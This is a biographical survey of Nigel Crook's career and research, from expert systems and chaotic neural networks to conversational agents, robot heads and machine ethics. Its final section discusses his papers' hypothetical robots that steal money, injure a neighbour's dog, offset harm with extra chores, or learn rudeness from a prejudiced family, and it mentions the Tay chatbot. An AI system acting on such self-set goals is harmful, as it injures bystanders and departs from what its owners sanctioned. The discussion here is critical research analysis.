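# Nigel Crook: career and research in artificial intelligence, robotics and machine ethics

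## Education, university posts and the Institute for Ethical AI

Nigel Crook is a British computer scientist who has worked in artificial intelligence since the mid-1980s. He is Professor of AI and Robotics at Oxford Brookes University and Dean of Research and Innovation in its Faculty of Health, Science and Technology. He also founded the university's Institute for Ethical AI, which advises businesses and builds software for them.

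Crook began with expert systems, programs that reason from rules and facts taken from human specialists. He then worked on neural networks, programs made of simple connected units whose connection strengths are learned from data, and later on talking characters and robots. More recently he has written about moral machines, meaning AI systems or robots that can recognise the ethical consequences of their actions and respond to them. He wants such machines to have moral competence, the degree to which a machine can recognise and follow what is morally acceptable in a situation.

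### From Lancaster to a deanship

Crook grew up in Bolton, in northern England, and studied Computing and Philosophy at Lancaster University. The fullest account of his early career is Duckles's *A Carmelite monk working in AI*, an interview that the Diocese of Oxford published in April 2018. The title refers to Crook's plan, from the age of 14, to join a Carmelite monastery, but he chose another path at Lancaster.

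Sources disagree about when he graduated. OCTAI, an Oxford research project on theology and artificial intelligence to which he belongs, says 1982, while ExpertFile, an online directory of experts, says 1985. He may have started his degree in 1982 and finished in 1985, since a bachelor's degree in England normally takes three years and, according to Duckles, he began his doctorate in 1985. This is a guess, though, and it contradicts OCTAI's explicit wording.

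Crook moved to Oxford Polytechnic, which became Oxford Brookes University in 1992, for his doctorate. He worked on expert systems for the Special Care Baby Unit at the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford. A typical expert system of that period stored its knowledge as if-then rules. The program applied the rules whose conditions matched the facts about a patient, then used the conclusions in further rules until it reached a recommendation. A doctor who doubted the recommendation could, in principle, ask to see the chain of rules behind it.

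This may explain why OCTAI uses the more modern phrase "explainable intelligent machines" for the same PhD. An expert system that can explain its reasoning fits both descriptions. Neither Duckles nor OCTAI gives the thesis title, which would settle the matter, and ExpertFile gives only the subject, computer science, and the year of the award, 1991. Crook's later supervision offers some support for OCTAI's description. His Oxford Brookes University staff profile, *Professor Nigel Crook*, lists a student who began working under him in 1995 on automated explanation facilities for neural networks, which are harder to explain than expert systems because they have no written rules.

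Crook became a lecturer in knowledge engineering, which involves putting specialists' knowledge into a form that a program can use. Duckles does not date the appointment. The staff profile lists his first research student as starting in 1990, on expert systems for forecasting, so he was probably teaching before he had his own doctorate. His students' thesis topics give a rough chronology of his interests, with projects starting on a neural architecture in 1992, chaotic neural networks in 1997, and a humanoid head and neck in 2011. Tjeerd olde Scheper, one of the students who worked on chaotic networks, stayed on as a colleague and eventually took over the AI and robotics group that Crook had led.

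Crook twice considered ordination, and the second time he enrolled for a Diploma in Biblical and Theological Studies at Wycliffe Hall, an Anglican theological college in the University of Oxford. He passed with Distinction, according to OCTAI. He resigned from Brookes and began working with leaders of the Oxford Centre for Christian Apologetics, the reasoned defence of Christian belief. They advised him to do apologetics from inside a university. He found a postdoctoral post with the Oxford Computational Linguistics Group, on a European project called Companions that built conversational characters.

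Crook told Duckles that the post drew him towards AI that deals with ordinary people, and that he then decided to build a career in AI and use it as a basis for apologetics. He had connected theology with AI before he wrote about moral machines, so the theology in his later work on robots is not incidental.

The dates of this period are uncertain. The order of events in the interview places the diploma and the postdoctoral post after 2004. He was back at Brookes as head of the Department of Computing and Communication Technologies by 1 May 2014, when CNBC quoted him under that title in an article that ExpertFile lists. The staff profile does not make the dates more precise, because it lists research students under his name throughout those years, with no gap after he resigned.

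As head of department he opened a cognitive robotics laboratory. He also led the Intelligent Systems Engineering Research Centre, one of the university's two computing research centres, from 2014 to 2018. Those years come from Oxford Brookes University's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, which its computer scientists submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research. According to the same document, he was promoted to professor between 2014 and 2020 for "his leadership role within the university", while his colleague Fabio Cuzzolin was promoted in that period for outstanding research. ExpertFile's summary of a press item from August 2016 already calls Crook "Prof", which would put his promotion between 2014 and the summer of 2016.

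He then moved into faculty management, and by September 2019 he was Associate Dean for Research and Knowledge Exchange in the Faculty of Technology, Design and Environment, a job that covers research strategy and dealings with outside organisations. It is hard to tell when he became dean. The institute's web page still listed him as associate dean in September 2025, and a page for one of the university's research institutes listed him as dean in April 2026, but Brookes is slow to update such pages. His own profile gives his title as dean but describes the associate dean's duties.

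Alongside these posts, Crook reviews research proposals for the European Commission and has sat on a panel for UK Research and Innovation's scheme for future research leaders. His link with Wycliffe Hall continued after the diploma. The page *Nigel Crook* from OCCA, the apologetics centre he once worked with, lists him in 2026 as the college's Scientist in Residence. He is also on the core team of the theology and AI project with Michael Burdett, Andrew Davison, Patricia Shaw and five others, according to OCTAI's *Oxford Oath for AI Practitioners*.

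### The Institute for Ethical AI

Crook founded the institute while he was moving from head of department to associate dean. His Oxford Brookes University profile dates its formal launch to summer 2019, but the university's 2021 research submission gives February 2020. The later date is probably right, because the submission was written after the event. Much of the profile dates from about 2018, when its list of press appearances ends, so "summer 2019" may well have been a plan. The institute was at work before either date. In an April 2019 press statement, Crook advertised its experience with law firms, banks and advertising companies.

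In the submission, Oxford Brookes University described the institute as a virtual centre, meaning that it drew on staff from existing departments in business, social science, health and life sciences, and computing. Its mission was to promote the ethical development and use of AI, with a focus on "trustworthy AI solutions for business and society". It was also part of the university's response to the government's Industrial Strategy, and it had to cover its own costs. The plan was to start with human resources and law, and to form a group in each sector that firms would pay to join.

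That commercial purpose shaped the institute's services. According to Oxford Brookes University's *The Institute for Ethical AI*, its staff examined clients' data and AI systems for bias, interpretability (whether a person can tell why the system gave its answer), brittleness (whether small changes in the input break it) and robustness. They also classified each system's risks, advised on the controls it needed and built software to order. In a recorded talk, *Live Show with Professor Nigel Crook*, Crook said the institute also advised businesses on the ethics of products that AI vendors were trying to sell them. Members of its team also worked on public policy, sitting on law commission working groups on problems such as online hate, according to *Institute for Ethical AI*, an entry in the national directory of research centres Mapping the Arts and Humanities.

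The same web page promised clients that simple improvements in data analysis could bring substantial gains in profit. That is a legitimate promise, but a different one from making AI ethical, and Crook's own account of his aims places commercial and ethical goals close together. *Prof Nigel Crook PFHEA MIEEE*, a short research profile from The Global Academy, describes his hope of building values and virtues into machines so that they keep to ethical norms or act in line with a particular organisation's "values and brand". Whether a machine that keeps to a company's brand behaves well depends on the company.

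Crook and Kevin Maynard co-directed the institute. Esra Karahasanoglu was assistant director for software engineering, and Arijit Mitra was head of innovation. The academic members included olde Scheper, the legal scholar Chara Bakalis, and Matthias Rolf, a computer scientist who joined Brookes in 2016 and wrote several papers on robot ethics with Crook.

### Grants and results

The largest sum went to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Analysis Incubator (AIDA), a centre for helping professional firms adopt AI. Research England, which funds research in English universities, gave £1,257,000 and Brookes added £654,000, for a total of about £1.9 million. OxLEP, Oxfordshire's local enterprise partnership, announced the award in September 2019. AIDA was one of 20 University Enterprise Zones, part of a government scheme to bring universities and small businesses together. Crook led the project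 and expected it to serve lawyers, insurers, planners, human resources departments and the creative industries through consultancy, training and contract research.

Hatch's *Interim Evaluation of the RED UEZ Programme* (2020) is the closest thing to an outside evaluation of AIDA. Research England hired Hatch, a consultancy, to review all 20 zones, and Hatch interviewed the head of each. At Brookes it found a sliding scale of fees, with small, young firms paying less, and a partnership with Oxford Innovation, a company that ran 11 business accelerators around the country. The pandemic had delayed the programme, and eight of the 20 projects had not begun to deliver services by October 2020. Seventeen projects had set targets for the number of businesses they would help, and together they had reached 38% of the total. Those figures came from the project leaders and cover the whole programme,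 and Hatch concluded that it was too early to judge the economic effect. The report is evidence that AIDA had a sensible design, but Hatch could not tell whether the firms that used AIDA did better than they would have done without it.

University Alliance, which represents Brookes and other universities, said the institute had "quickly established itself as a key player", citing the institute's funding as evidence.

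The project with Moorcrofts, a corporate law firm in Marlow, west of London, is better documented. Moorcrofts (2019) announced in April of that year that it and Brookes had won a grant from Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, and Research England to develop software for managing contracts. Oxford Brookes University's *Machine Learning and Robotics Group (MLR)* puts the grant at £284,000. The intended customers were small and medium-sized companies, many of which sign contracts without legal advice because they cannot afford it.

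Law Gazette reported that the software would mainly use topic modelling, a statistical method. Roughly, the program learns from a set of documents which words tend to appear together, treats each cluster as a topic, and then estimates which topics a new passage contains. Moorcrofts supplied contracts to train the program, which would then mark the parts of a new contract that a person should read. Crook, who oversaw the project, thought the method suited law because legal vocabulary is smaller and better defined than ordinary language. Under the institute's membership plan, up to 30 firms would pay to try a prototype.

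Moorcrofts forecast that the software would cut the cost of reviewing a 30-page contract from between £1,000 and £3,000 to between £500 and £1,000. The legal work would fall from two to six hours to between 45 minutes and three hours, a cut of 63% at the low end and 50% at the high end. Moorcrofts also mentioned a rise in productivity of "up to 80%", without explaining how it reached that figure. All of these figures date from before the software existed.

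Eighteen months later, Moorcrofts' *Public preview of ContrAI* (2020) invited companies to demonstrations of a suite with a contract database, an editor that caught undefined terms and broken cross-references, and a system for approving changes during a negotiation. These parts need little or no AI, and staff had to fill the database by hand at first. In September 2020 the team was still developing automatic contract review, the part that depended on the Institute for Ethical AI. A client would state how much liability it could accept and which clauses it insisted on, and the program would colour each section of a contract green, amber or red.

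Oxford Brookes University now describes ContrAI as the project's commercial outcome and says it uses AI to help identify important clauses. The grant led to working software, but the university's account has no figures for how often the software marks the right clauses, how much time it saves, or how many firms use it, so the forecast savings remain unconfirmed.

Innovate UK paid Brookes £54,993 for GenEthics, a project Crook led from 2 May to 13 October 2023. His Oxford Brookes profile lists the funding and dates but doesn't describe the work or its results. The institute's page lists two more projects without amounts. One, also funded by Innovate UK, was a software tool to make it cheaper for companies to join up their IT systems. The other, RESISTIRÉ, was a European project on how the pandemic risked widening inequalities, for which Brookes coordinated an app and the display of data.

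Crook did this kind of work before the institute existed. In March 2015 he became lead academic on a £143,000 Knowledge Transfer Partnership with Meta Vision Systems to apply computer vision to robotic welding. Under this scheme, government helps to pay for a university to solve a company's technical problem.

His work with the World Economic Forum is the least documented item on the list. ExpertFile has one sentence stating that he is working with the Forum, IBM and the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. It gives no project, date or publication, and biographies in such directories usually come from the expert or the employer. He may well have advised all three, but it is unknown what he did for them or whether anything came of it.

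### The Centre for AI, Culture and Society

The institute seems to have become the Centre for AI, Culture and Society at Brookes in 2024. Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Centre for AI, Culture and Society (CAICS)* gives that year as the centre's founding date, and the centre's contact address is still EthicalAI@brookes.ac.uk. The centre studies how digital design affects people and culture, and its methods include simulations, citizen science, art practice and writing algorithms.

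Oxford Brookes University's page *Centre for AI, Culture and Society (CAICS)* provides more evidence of continuity. Large parts of it repeat the institute's page almost word for word, with "Centre" in place of "Institute". It describes the software tool that the institute had developed as "developed by the Centre". It lists the same three active projects, including AIDA, and four of the five people in its staff table were members of the institute.

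This evidence suggests that the new centre succeeded the institute, but does not prove it, because the university kept a page for the institute online until at least September 2025, which listed an assistant director of the centre among the institute's staff. Both names were in use for a year or more. In July 2026, Crook's profile still listed him as founding director of the institute. The most likely explanation is that Brookes moved the institute's people and projects into the centre and was slow to stop using the old name, but it does not appear to have announced a replacement.

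The centre has a lower position in the university than the institute had. It is one of six research groups in the Artificial Intelligence, Data Analysis and Systems Institute, which Cuzzolin, Rolf and Alex Rast lead. Oxford Brookes University's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Analysis and Systems (AIDAS) Institute* lists Crook among its staff as a dean, not as the head of any group.

It is uncertain whether he directs the centre. OCTAI named him as its director in July 2026. The centre's own staff table omitted him that month, and his university profile listed the centre but gave him no title there. In April 2025 the magazine Seen & Unseen still introduced him as director of the Institute for Ethical AI.

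The staff table omits Crook, but it also omits Selin Nugent, whom the university elsewhere calls the centre's assistant director, so it evidently does not list everyone in charge. The old institute's page also left Crook out of its table of members and listed him in a separate leadership panel. OCTAI is a project he helps to run and would have little reason to invent a title for him. He was probably the centre's director in mid-2026, though this conclusion rests on that one biography. His post as dean is better documented, since several of the university's own pages from 2026 give it.

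## Neural networks, conversational agents and robots

Some of Crook's early work on neural networks dealt with how to explain answers that do not come from written rules, a problem that expert systems largely avoid.

### Explaining a neural network's decision

A feedforward neural network passes numbers in one direction, from its inputs through layers of units to its outputs. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by connection strengths, called weights, adds the results, and passes on a rescaled version of the sum. Everything the network has learned is in the weights, but people can't see from a list of several hundred weights why a particular patient or loan applicant got a particular answer.

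Crook's Oxford Brookes University profile lists P. Howes both as his first research student, who worked on expert systems, and as a later doctoral student, who worked on explaining neural networks. These are probably the same person. If so, Howes and Crook moved from expert systems to neural networks together.

Other researchers had already found ways to extract if-then rules from a trained network. In *Using input parameter influences to support the decisions of feedforward neural networks*, Howes and Crook (1999) accepted that such rules help, but pointed out that the rules do not show how important each input is compared with the others, or how sensitive the output is to each one. They discussed three related measures of influence to go alongside the rules.

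A made-up network, not one of Howes and Crook's formulas, illustrates why importance and sensitivity need separate measures. Suppose the output is σ(2a + 0.5b − 1), where a and b are the inputs and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. With a = 1 and b = 0, the output is 0.731. Raising a by 0.1 increases the output to 0.769, while raising b by 0.1 increases it only to 0.741, so the output is about four times as sensitive to a.

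With a = 3, the output is 0.993, and raising a by another 0.1 adds only 0.001, so the output is almost insensitive to a. Yet a is the whole reason the output is high, because setting a to 0 would lower it to 0.269.

As of 2026, measuring the influence of inputs is still a standard way to explain a model's output, though researchers studying large language models also look inside the network for the features that produce an answer.

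### Computing with chaos

Crook's other work on neural networks used chaos. A chaotic system follows rules without randomness, but nobody can predict it for long because a tiny difference in the starting point keeps growing. A simple example is to start with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x). The table, which is not taken from Crook's papers, shows the results for two starting values that differ by 0.001.

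| Step | First value | Second value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0176 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.2576 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.6202 | 0.577 |

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the usual measure of how fast such gaps grow. On average, a small gap grows in proportion to e^(λt) over t steps. For this rule λ is about 0.69, so the gap doubles at each step on average. The artificial neurons in Crook's experiments were only weakly chaotic, with λ of about 0.01, so a small gap takes about 70 steps to double.

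Three of his doctoral students worked on chaotic networks: Tjeerd olde Scheper on chaos and information, M. Hawarat on networks that adapt, and Wee Jin Goh on what such networks can compute. *Nonlinear dynamics in neural computation* (olde Scheper and Crook, 2006) is a tutorial on the main approaches for newcomers to the field.

Crook's own proposal was "nonlinear transient computation". His blog post *Mind is motion (Part 2)* (2015) describes an input as a "kick" to a chaotic system. The kick pushes the system off its usual path, and the route it takes back, called the transient, depends on the kick's size and direction. Simple readout units monitor this route and learn which routes correspond to each kind of input. Similar inputs produce similar routes at first, but chaos then drives them apart.

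Crook (2006), in *Nonlinear Transient Computation and Variable Noise Tolerance*, used two neurons to compute with transients, the temporary disturbances that inputs cause. Liquid state machines, an earlier design by other researchers, also compute with transients but need a large pool of neurons. One of Crook's two neurons is a pacemaker, which settles into a regular rhythm when it receives its own delayed output. The second neuron synchronizes with it. While an input arrives, the machine cuts the link between them, so the input disturbs the second neuron's rhythm. The link then gradually returns, and the disturbance fades.

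To test the effect of noise, Crook used a pattern of five input lines, each carrying up to four brief pulses, or spikes, at random times within 100 time steps. He set three readout neurons to fire when the machine's response matched its response to this pattern. The first watched steps 0 to 100 of the response, the second steps 50 to 150 and the third steps 100 to 200. He then shifted the input spikes in time by random amounts, increasing the noise level from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.01, with 100 runs at each level. (He gives the total as 400,000 runs, but these settings produce about 40,000.)

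Up to a noise level of 0.2, all three neurons fired every time. Above that, the third soon stopped firing in most runs, the second's firing declined more slowly, and the first still fired in a significant number of runs at the highest level. The early part of the response therefore roughly identifies the input pattern, and the later part shows whether the match is exact. Crook thought this might help in speech recognition, where a program may need to recognise both the word and the speaker. The experiment used artificial spikes, not speech.

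These neurons were hard to control, so Goh and Crook (2007), in *Pattern Recognition using Chaotic Transients*, replaced them with the Lorenz system, a much-studied set of three equations:

dx/dt = a(y − x), dy/dt = x(b − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − cz

Each measurement in the input gets its own trajectory through the system. The program multiplies the measurements by weights, adds the result to the starting points, and runs the system for 250 steps. It takes 25 samples, ten steps apart, and sums the coordinates at each one. Perceptrons, which are simple trainable units, receive the samples as input, with one perceptron for each class.

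On its own, a perceptron can only separate classes with a straight line or flat surface, so it fails when one class has two clusters with another class between them. But in the Lorenz system, trajectories from the two clusters repeatedly come together and move apart. The perceptron can learn to give most weight to the moments when they are together and the other class is elsewhere.

Goh and Crook compared their classifier with two established ones, a support vector machine and a multilayer perceptron, on three public datasets. They trained each classifier on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, rotating which tenth was held out.

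| Dataset | Chaotic classifier | Support vector machine | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 95.42% | 96.28% | 95.27% |
| Iris flowers | 92.22% | 92.87% | 95.73% |
| Sonar echoes | 77.87% | 84.82% | 83.11% |

Goh and Crook called the results comparable, which is fair for breast cancer, but on sonar echoes the chaotic classifier made nearly 50% more errors than the support vector machine. Its appeal was that training would take less computation, since only the perceptrons have to learn, but they gave no training times. The work shows that a simple chaotic system can do useful classification, but not that it outperforms ordinary methods.

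### Talking about the working day

In the Companions project, Crook moved from working with small artificial patterns to working with ordinary conversation. The European Commission funded the project, which had 15 European partners, according to Duckles. Crook's collaborators included Stephen Pulman at Oxford and Marc Cavazza's team at Teesside University. The project's avatar, Samuela, was an embodied conversational agent, an animated character that talks with a person using speech, facial expressions and gestures. She was designed to talk sympathetically with an office worker about their day.

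Such a program needs to identify the purpose of a remark as well as its topic. Researchers call this purpose the dialogue act, such as asking, answering, rejecting or closing the conversation. Programs usually learn to recognise dialogue acts from conversations that people have labelled by hand, but labelling is slow and expensive. In *Unsupervised Classification of Dialogue Acts using a Dirichlet Process Mixture Model*, Crook, Granell and Pulman (2009) tried to group remarks without any labels.

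Their method, the Chinese restaurant process, lets them group remarks without choosing the number of groups in advance. Each remark is a customer entering a restaurant with endless tables, and each table is a group. If N customers are already seated, the next one joins a table of n people with probability n/(α + N) and starts a new table with probability α/(α + N). A larger α makes new groups more likely. For example, if α = 1 and there are three people at one table and one at another, the next customer joins the first table with probability 3/5, joins the second with probability 1/5, and starts a new one with probability 1/5.

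After this first seating, the program repeatedly picks a customer at random and reseats them. The choice of table now also depends on how well the words in the remark fit each table's typical words. The program then adjusts each table's typical words towards those of the customers sitting there. It treats each remark as a bag of words, ignoring word order and everything said before.

The researchers used 900 Spanish dialogues about train times and fares, in which a person secretly played the computer. After 1.5 million rounds, the program had found 54 groups of remarks; the ideal number was 72. Thirty groups contained only the system's remarks, 22 contained only the callers', and two contained both. Separating the two sides was fairly easy because the system's remarks came from prepared sentences.

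The callers' remarks are a better test. One group held 896 questions and 124 answers, and mainly concerned departure times. Another combined 909 closings with 327 rejections, an understandable mistake because "No thank you" can be either. Distinguishing them would require context, which the method ignores. Crook and colleagues also warned that the method might not work with wider topics and vocabularies, which is a serious limitation for a project about free conversation.

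*Interaction Strategies for an Affective Conversational Agent*, an October 2011 paper by Smith, Crook and colleagues, described the complete companion. The companion covered more than 40 work topics, from meetings to redundancies. Speech recognition turned the user's words into text, while other components estimated emotion from the voice and the words. A language component searched the text for people, organisations and events, and a dialogue manager, based on earlier work by Johan Boye, asked questions to fill in missing information.

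Once it had enough information, the companion classified the main event as an improvement or a setback and checked whether the user's mood suited that event. It could then congratulate, sympathise, reassure or warn. In one example, the user complained of office politics and possible redundancies. The companion determined that the redundancies had not happened yet and reassured the user by pointing out that hostile colleagues would have no influence on the decision.

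These speeches ran to several sentences, and they gave users both time and reason to interrupt. As Crook, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *Handling User Interruptions in an Embodied Conversational Agent*, noted, unasked-for advice about a stressful situation may even provoke an interruption. The companion first checked whether the user's voice was loud and long enough to be a real interruption and not just a murmur of agreement. If so, it stopped talking, looked surprised or irritated, and recorded how much of its speech it had delivered. It then had three options:

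- Continue, if the user had added nothing new, as with "I couldn't agree with you more".
- Replan, if the user had corrected it. When a user explained that the problem was extra work and not redundancy, the companion rewrote only the part of the speech that it had not yet delivered.
- Abort, if the user rejected the conversation, for example by refusing to talk about work.

By 2012, Crook, Debora Field and their colleagues had refined this with rules drawn from recordings of people interrupting each other. The program now recovered from an interruption by responding to it and then returning to the subject. The rules were still brittle, and the program could miss a question that did not begin with a word such as "what" or "who".

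Smith and colleagues tested the companion on 12 people, in sessions of two and a half to three hours. The speech recogniser had an error rate of 37%, even though each participant had trained it to their voice. The team had designed quick acknowledgements to arrive within 0.7 seconds and full replies within three, but they took 2.28 and 6.47 seconds on average. Participants minded the wait less than not knowing whether a reply was coming, and were most frustrated when they started speaking again and the companion talked over them.

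The questionnaire scores could range from −24 to +24. Participants gave the companion +10 for politeness and +11 for showing emotion at times, but −16 for natural conversation and −19 for always responding appropriately. Separate annotators judged about 69% of its emotional responses appropriate, but they worked from the speech recogniser's text, so a sensible reply to a misheard sentence counted as appropriate. The annotators' scores were lowest when people talked without a script. The evaluation did not measure the handling of interruptions separately, so there is little evidence of how well it worked, although its design is detailed.

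Conversational systems in 2026 use large language models in place of most of these hand-built parts, and some can listen while they speak. They still handle interruptions unreliably, and may ignore them, lose a correction they had accepted, or abandon the original task.

### Artie, Eddie and the movement of a robot's head

Back at Brookes, Crook's cognitive robotics laboratory acquired a RoboThespian, a ready-built humanoid robot from Engineered Arts, and named it Artie. The company's *Oxford Brookes University* dates the installation to autumn 2013. Artie could act out film scenes and interact with people, and it distracted the doctoral students so much that the university moved it to another building, according to Duckles. Artie was also good publicity. In March 2014 a RoboThespian appeared on BBC Breakfast, and Artie visited the Ashmolean Museum in Oxford.

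The laboratory made its own robot, Eddie, a plastic skull on a mechanical neck. Stephen Barker built it for a part-time doctorate, with Crook as his director of studies. Most robot necks only rotate, but Barker wanted a robot whose head could also slide forwards or sideways without turning, as a human head can.

In *Design of a Biologically Inspired Humanoid Neck*, Barker, Fuente and colleagues gave Eddie four wooden vertebrae with ball-and-socket joints and steel springs between them. Eight air muscles do the work of four pairs of human neck muscles. Each has a bladder inside a braided mesh. When air enters, the muscle bulges and shortens, pulling on the skull. Air muscles can only pull, so they work in opposing pairs.

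In early tests Eddie could nod about 24 degrees forwards and 20 back, and tilt about 24 degrees to either side. Barker and colleagues compared this with about 30 and 25 degrees for people aged 60 to 80. This is a fairly easy standard, since younger necks are more flexible. The robot could not tilt sideways without nodding forwards by 12 to 14 degrees, probably because the front muscles were shorter than the others.

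For his thesis, *The Design, Analysis and Evaluation of a Biomimetic Humanoid Robotic Head* (2016), Barker also tested what people thought of the movement. He filmed Eddie, Artie and a human making similar head movements for 55 seconds each. All three wore the same black mask with lit eyes and mouth in darkness, so that viewers could judge only the motion. Twenty-five people rated each video from 1 to 5 on five scales, such as fake to natural and machinelike to humanlike.

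The overall ratings differed significantly (p < 0.001), and Barker reported that Eddie scored similarly to the human on naturalness, humanlikeness and consciousness. Barker, Izadi and colleagues (2017) were more cautious, finding Eddie's movements significantly more natural than a conventional robot head's but only "by trend" more lifelike. They found no differences in humanlikeness, consciousness or elegance.

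The masked comparison had only 25 viewers, so the lack of a clear difference between Eddie and the human does not show that they moved equally well. It left out deliberate sliding movements because neither Artie nor the human could make them. The comparison supports the claim that Eddie moved more naturally than Artie, but provides little evidence on whether the sliding movements, the main reason for the design, made people more comfortable with the robot.

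Crook was also interested in mirroring, the way people copy each other's body language to build a connection. He told Duckles that his group had researched this and found that "people thought a robot was more human and lifelike if it mimicked them". The interview does not include which robot they used, how many people took part or what the robot did in the comparison condition. The comparison condition matters most, because a robot that copies someone may also move more than one that does not, and people may find a moving robot more lifelike. A fair test would compare the mimicking robot with one that moved just as much, but at times unrelated to the person's movements.

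## How a robot might learn to behave well

Between 2016 and 2021, Crook co-wrote three papers on how a robot could learn to behave in ways that the people around it accept. All three draw on reinforcement learning, a method from computer science, and the last also draws on virtue ethics, an approach from moral philosophy.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. At each step it observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its way of choosing actions is called its policy, and it adjusts the policy to increase the expected value of

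r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away is worth 8.1 now. The program has no measure of success except the rewards its designer chose.

Virtue ethics is a family of ethical theories that start from good character and habit rather than rules or outcomes. An honest person usually tells the truth without consulting a rule or calculating what a lie would achieve. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) combine virtue ethics with reinforcement learning by treating a virtue as a stable part of a policy that persists when the rewards or the other agents change. This standard is hard for ordinary reinforcement learning to meet, because the program changes its policy whenever a different one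 would bring more reward.

### Robots that set their own goals

Engineers usually keep a robot within ethical limits by fixing its goals in advance. In *What if* (2016), Rolf and Crook considered robots that create new goals, without arguing that anyone should build them. A new goal can come from an instruction, such as when an owner sends a household robot to get cash from an ATM. A robot that has only worked in one home, where it may pick up anything its owner wants, might have no concept of property, so it might steal the money if it can't operate the machine.

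The robot can also set new goals on its own initiative. It might bake a cake because cakes make its owner happy, but use ingredients that a visitor is allergic to. Or it might notice that the neighbours' barking dog annoys its owner, and injure or kill the dog to keep it quiet.

Rolf and Crook gave three reasons why simple ethical rules would not prevent such mistakes:

- Designers cannot write rules for every situation, just as they cannot list every goal in advance.
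- Simple rules work badly when every option does harm, as in the trolley problem, where people die whatever one chooses.
- As designers add rules to cover more situations, it becomes harder to stop the rules from contradicting each other.

The first reason is the strongest, because the other two also apply to a robot that learns its values. Such a robot would still face situations in which every option does harm. Its values could also still conflict, and the conflict would be harder to find because the values would be stored as learned numbers instead of written rules that someone could check.

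Their alternative was a social value system, which gives the robot egocentric motivators, such as pain, curiosity and keeping itself running, and social motivators, such as empathy, obedience and the need for social acceptance. The designer fixes the egocentric ones, while the social ones change as people react to the robot. The robot uses both to estimate how much future reward each possible state of the world would bring. When it has nothing to do, it makes the most valuable state its goal. For example, it bakes a cake if it predicts that its owner will be grateful. It evaluates instructions the same way, so an order to steal should score badly if the robot expects people to disapprove.

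Obeying the order also earns the robot a reward, so whether it steals depends on whether the expected disapproval outweighs the value of obedience. Rolf and Crook did not say how to set that balance. The robot also learns about disapproval from people's reactions, so it may have to steal once before it learns not to. Rolf and Crook accepted that a robot in an unfamiliar situation would have to guess, and could misjudge what is good or bad.

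They also conceded that a robot that learns morality from people could acquire their moral failings. One of their examples was Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which many ordinary people obeyed instructions to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. The example weakens their proposal more than they acknowledged, because obedience is one of the motivators in their design.

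### From "ethical" to "socially acceptable"

In *From social interaction to ethical AI* (2018), Rolf, Crook and the roboticist Jochen Steil proposed that robots should learn what is socially acceptable rather than what is ideally ethical. They thought that the debate about robot ethics concentrated too much on dilemmas that people can't agree on either. To make this kind of learning possible, they gave the robot a need for social contact. Crook later pointed out that an agent without this need would not respond to punishments such as shunning.

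The 2018 paper is a research plan. Its main technical point is that reinforcement learning adds rewards into a single total, so a robot can offset harm with later good behaviour. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a household robot loses 3 points for hurting a visitor and gains 1 point for each chore. A robot that does three chores and hurts no one scores 3, but one that hurts a visitor and does ten chores scores 7, so the program learns to be rough.

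Needs are meant to prevent this, because satisfying one need does not make up for neglecting another. A person who is dying of thirst gains nothing from a second dinner. Rolf later developed a formula with this property, which Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022), in *Getting Priorities Right*, give as

score = −(e^(−V₁) + e^(−V₂) + …)

where V₁, V₂ and so on are the expected reward totals for the separate needs. The table applies it to the two robots, treating safety and chores as separate needs and ignoring the discount for later rewards.

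| Robot | Safety | Chores | Simple sum | Score with separate needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 3 | 3 | −1.05 |
| Rough | −3 | 10 | 7 | −20.09 |

The careful robot now scores higher, and the rough one cannot catch up by doing more chores. Even a million chores would leave its score at about −20.09, because the harm to the visitor alone contributes that much.

Keeping rewards separate has good theoretical support. Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that a single reward number cannot express most tasks with several objectives. Al-Husaini and Rolf also tested a version of the formula that gives some needs priority. Their simulated agent had to maintain its energy and health while exploring a grid, and they ran each method ten times for 100,000 steps. In the larger grid, the agent that summed its rewards had a clearly negative energy total 97% of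 the time and a negative health total 58% of the time. With separate needs, the figures fell to 10% and 2%, and the agent explored about as well.

That experiment tested self-preservation against curiosity, so it shows that the arithmetic works but not that it makes a robot behave ethically. The designer still has to decide which needs the robot has and which come first. Rewards within each need also still add up. If hurting a visitor and pleasing the owner both count towards "social acceptance", the robot can again offset the harm by pleasing the owner.

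A community with bad norms is a harder test. A robot might live with a family who despise their immigrant neighbours, and who laugh and praise it when it is rude to the neighbours but turn away when it is polite. Rudeness would then best satisfy the robot's social need. The neighbours' distress would count against rudeness only if the robot also needed their acceptance, and the 2016 design gives most weight to "important social partners", who here are the family. Having separate needs makes this worse, because success at other tasks cannot make up for a lack of approval, so a robot short of approval will give priority to regaining it.

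Something similar has already happened to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew less than 24 hours later, after it had learned racist and sexist statements from users. *Modelling a socialised chatbot using trust development in children* (Bridge, Raper and colleagues, 2021) proposed a chatbot that would be more selective about whom it learns from, as children are. This would help protect a robot from strangers who try to corrupt it, but less so from a family it has good reason to trust.

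Replacing "ethical" with "socially acceptable" gives engineers something they can observe, and in a decent household it might prevent most of the blunders in the 2016 examples. But by that standard, the robot in the prejudiced family is working correctly. To call its behaviour a fault, the designer needs a source of values other than the people around the robot.

### VirtuosA

Crook's next design, VirtuosA (short for "virtuous algorithm"), was for a robot that acquires virtuous habits by following a mentor's example. Crook and Corneli (2021) introduced it in *The Anatomy of moral agency*, which includes a worked scenario but does not report results from a running system.

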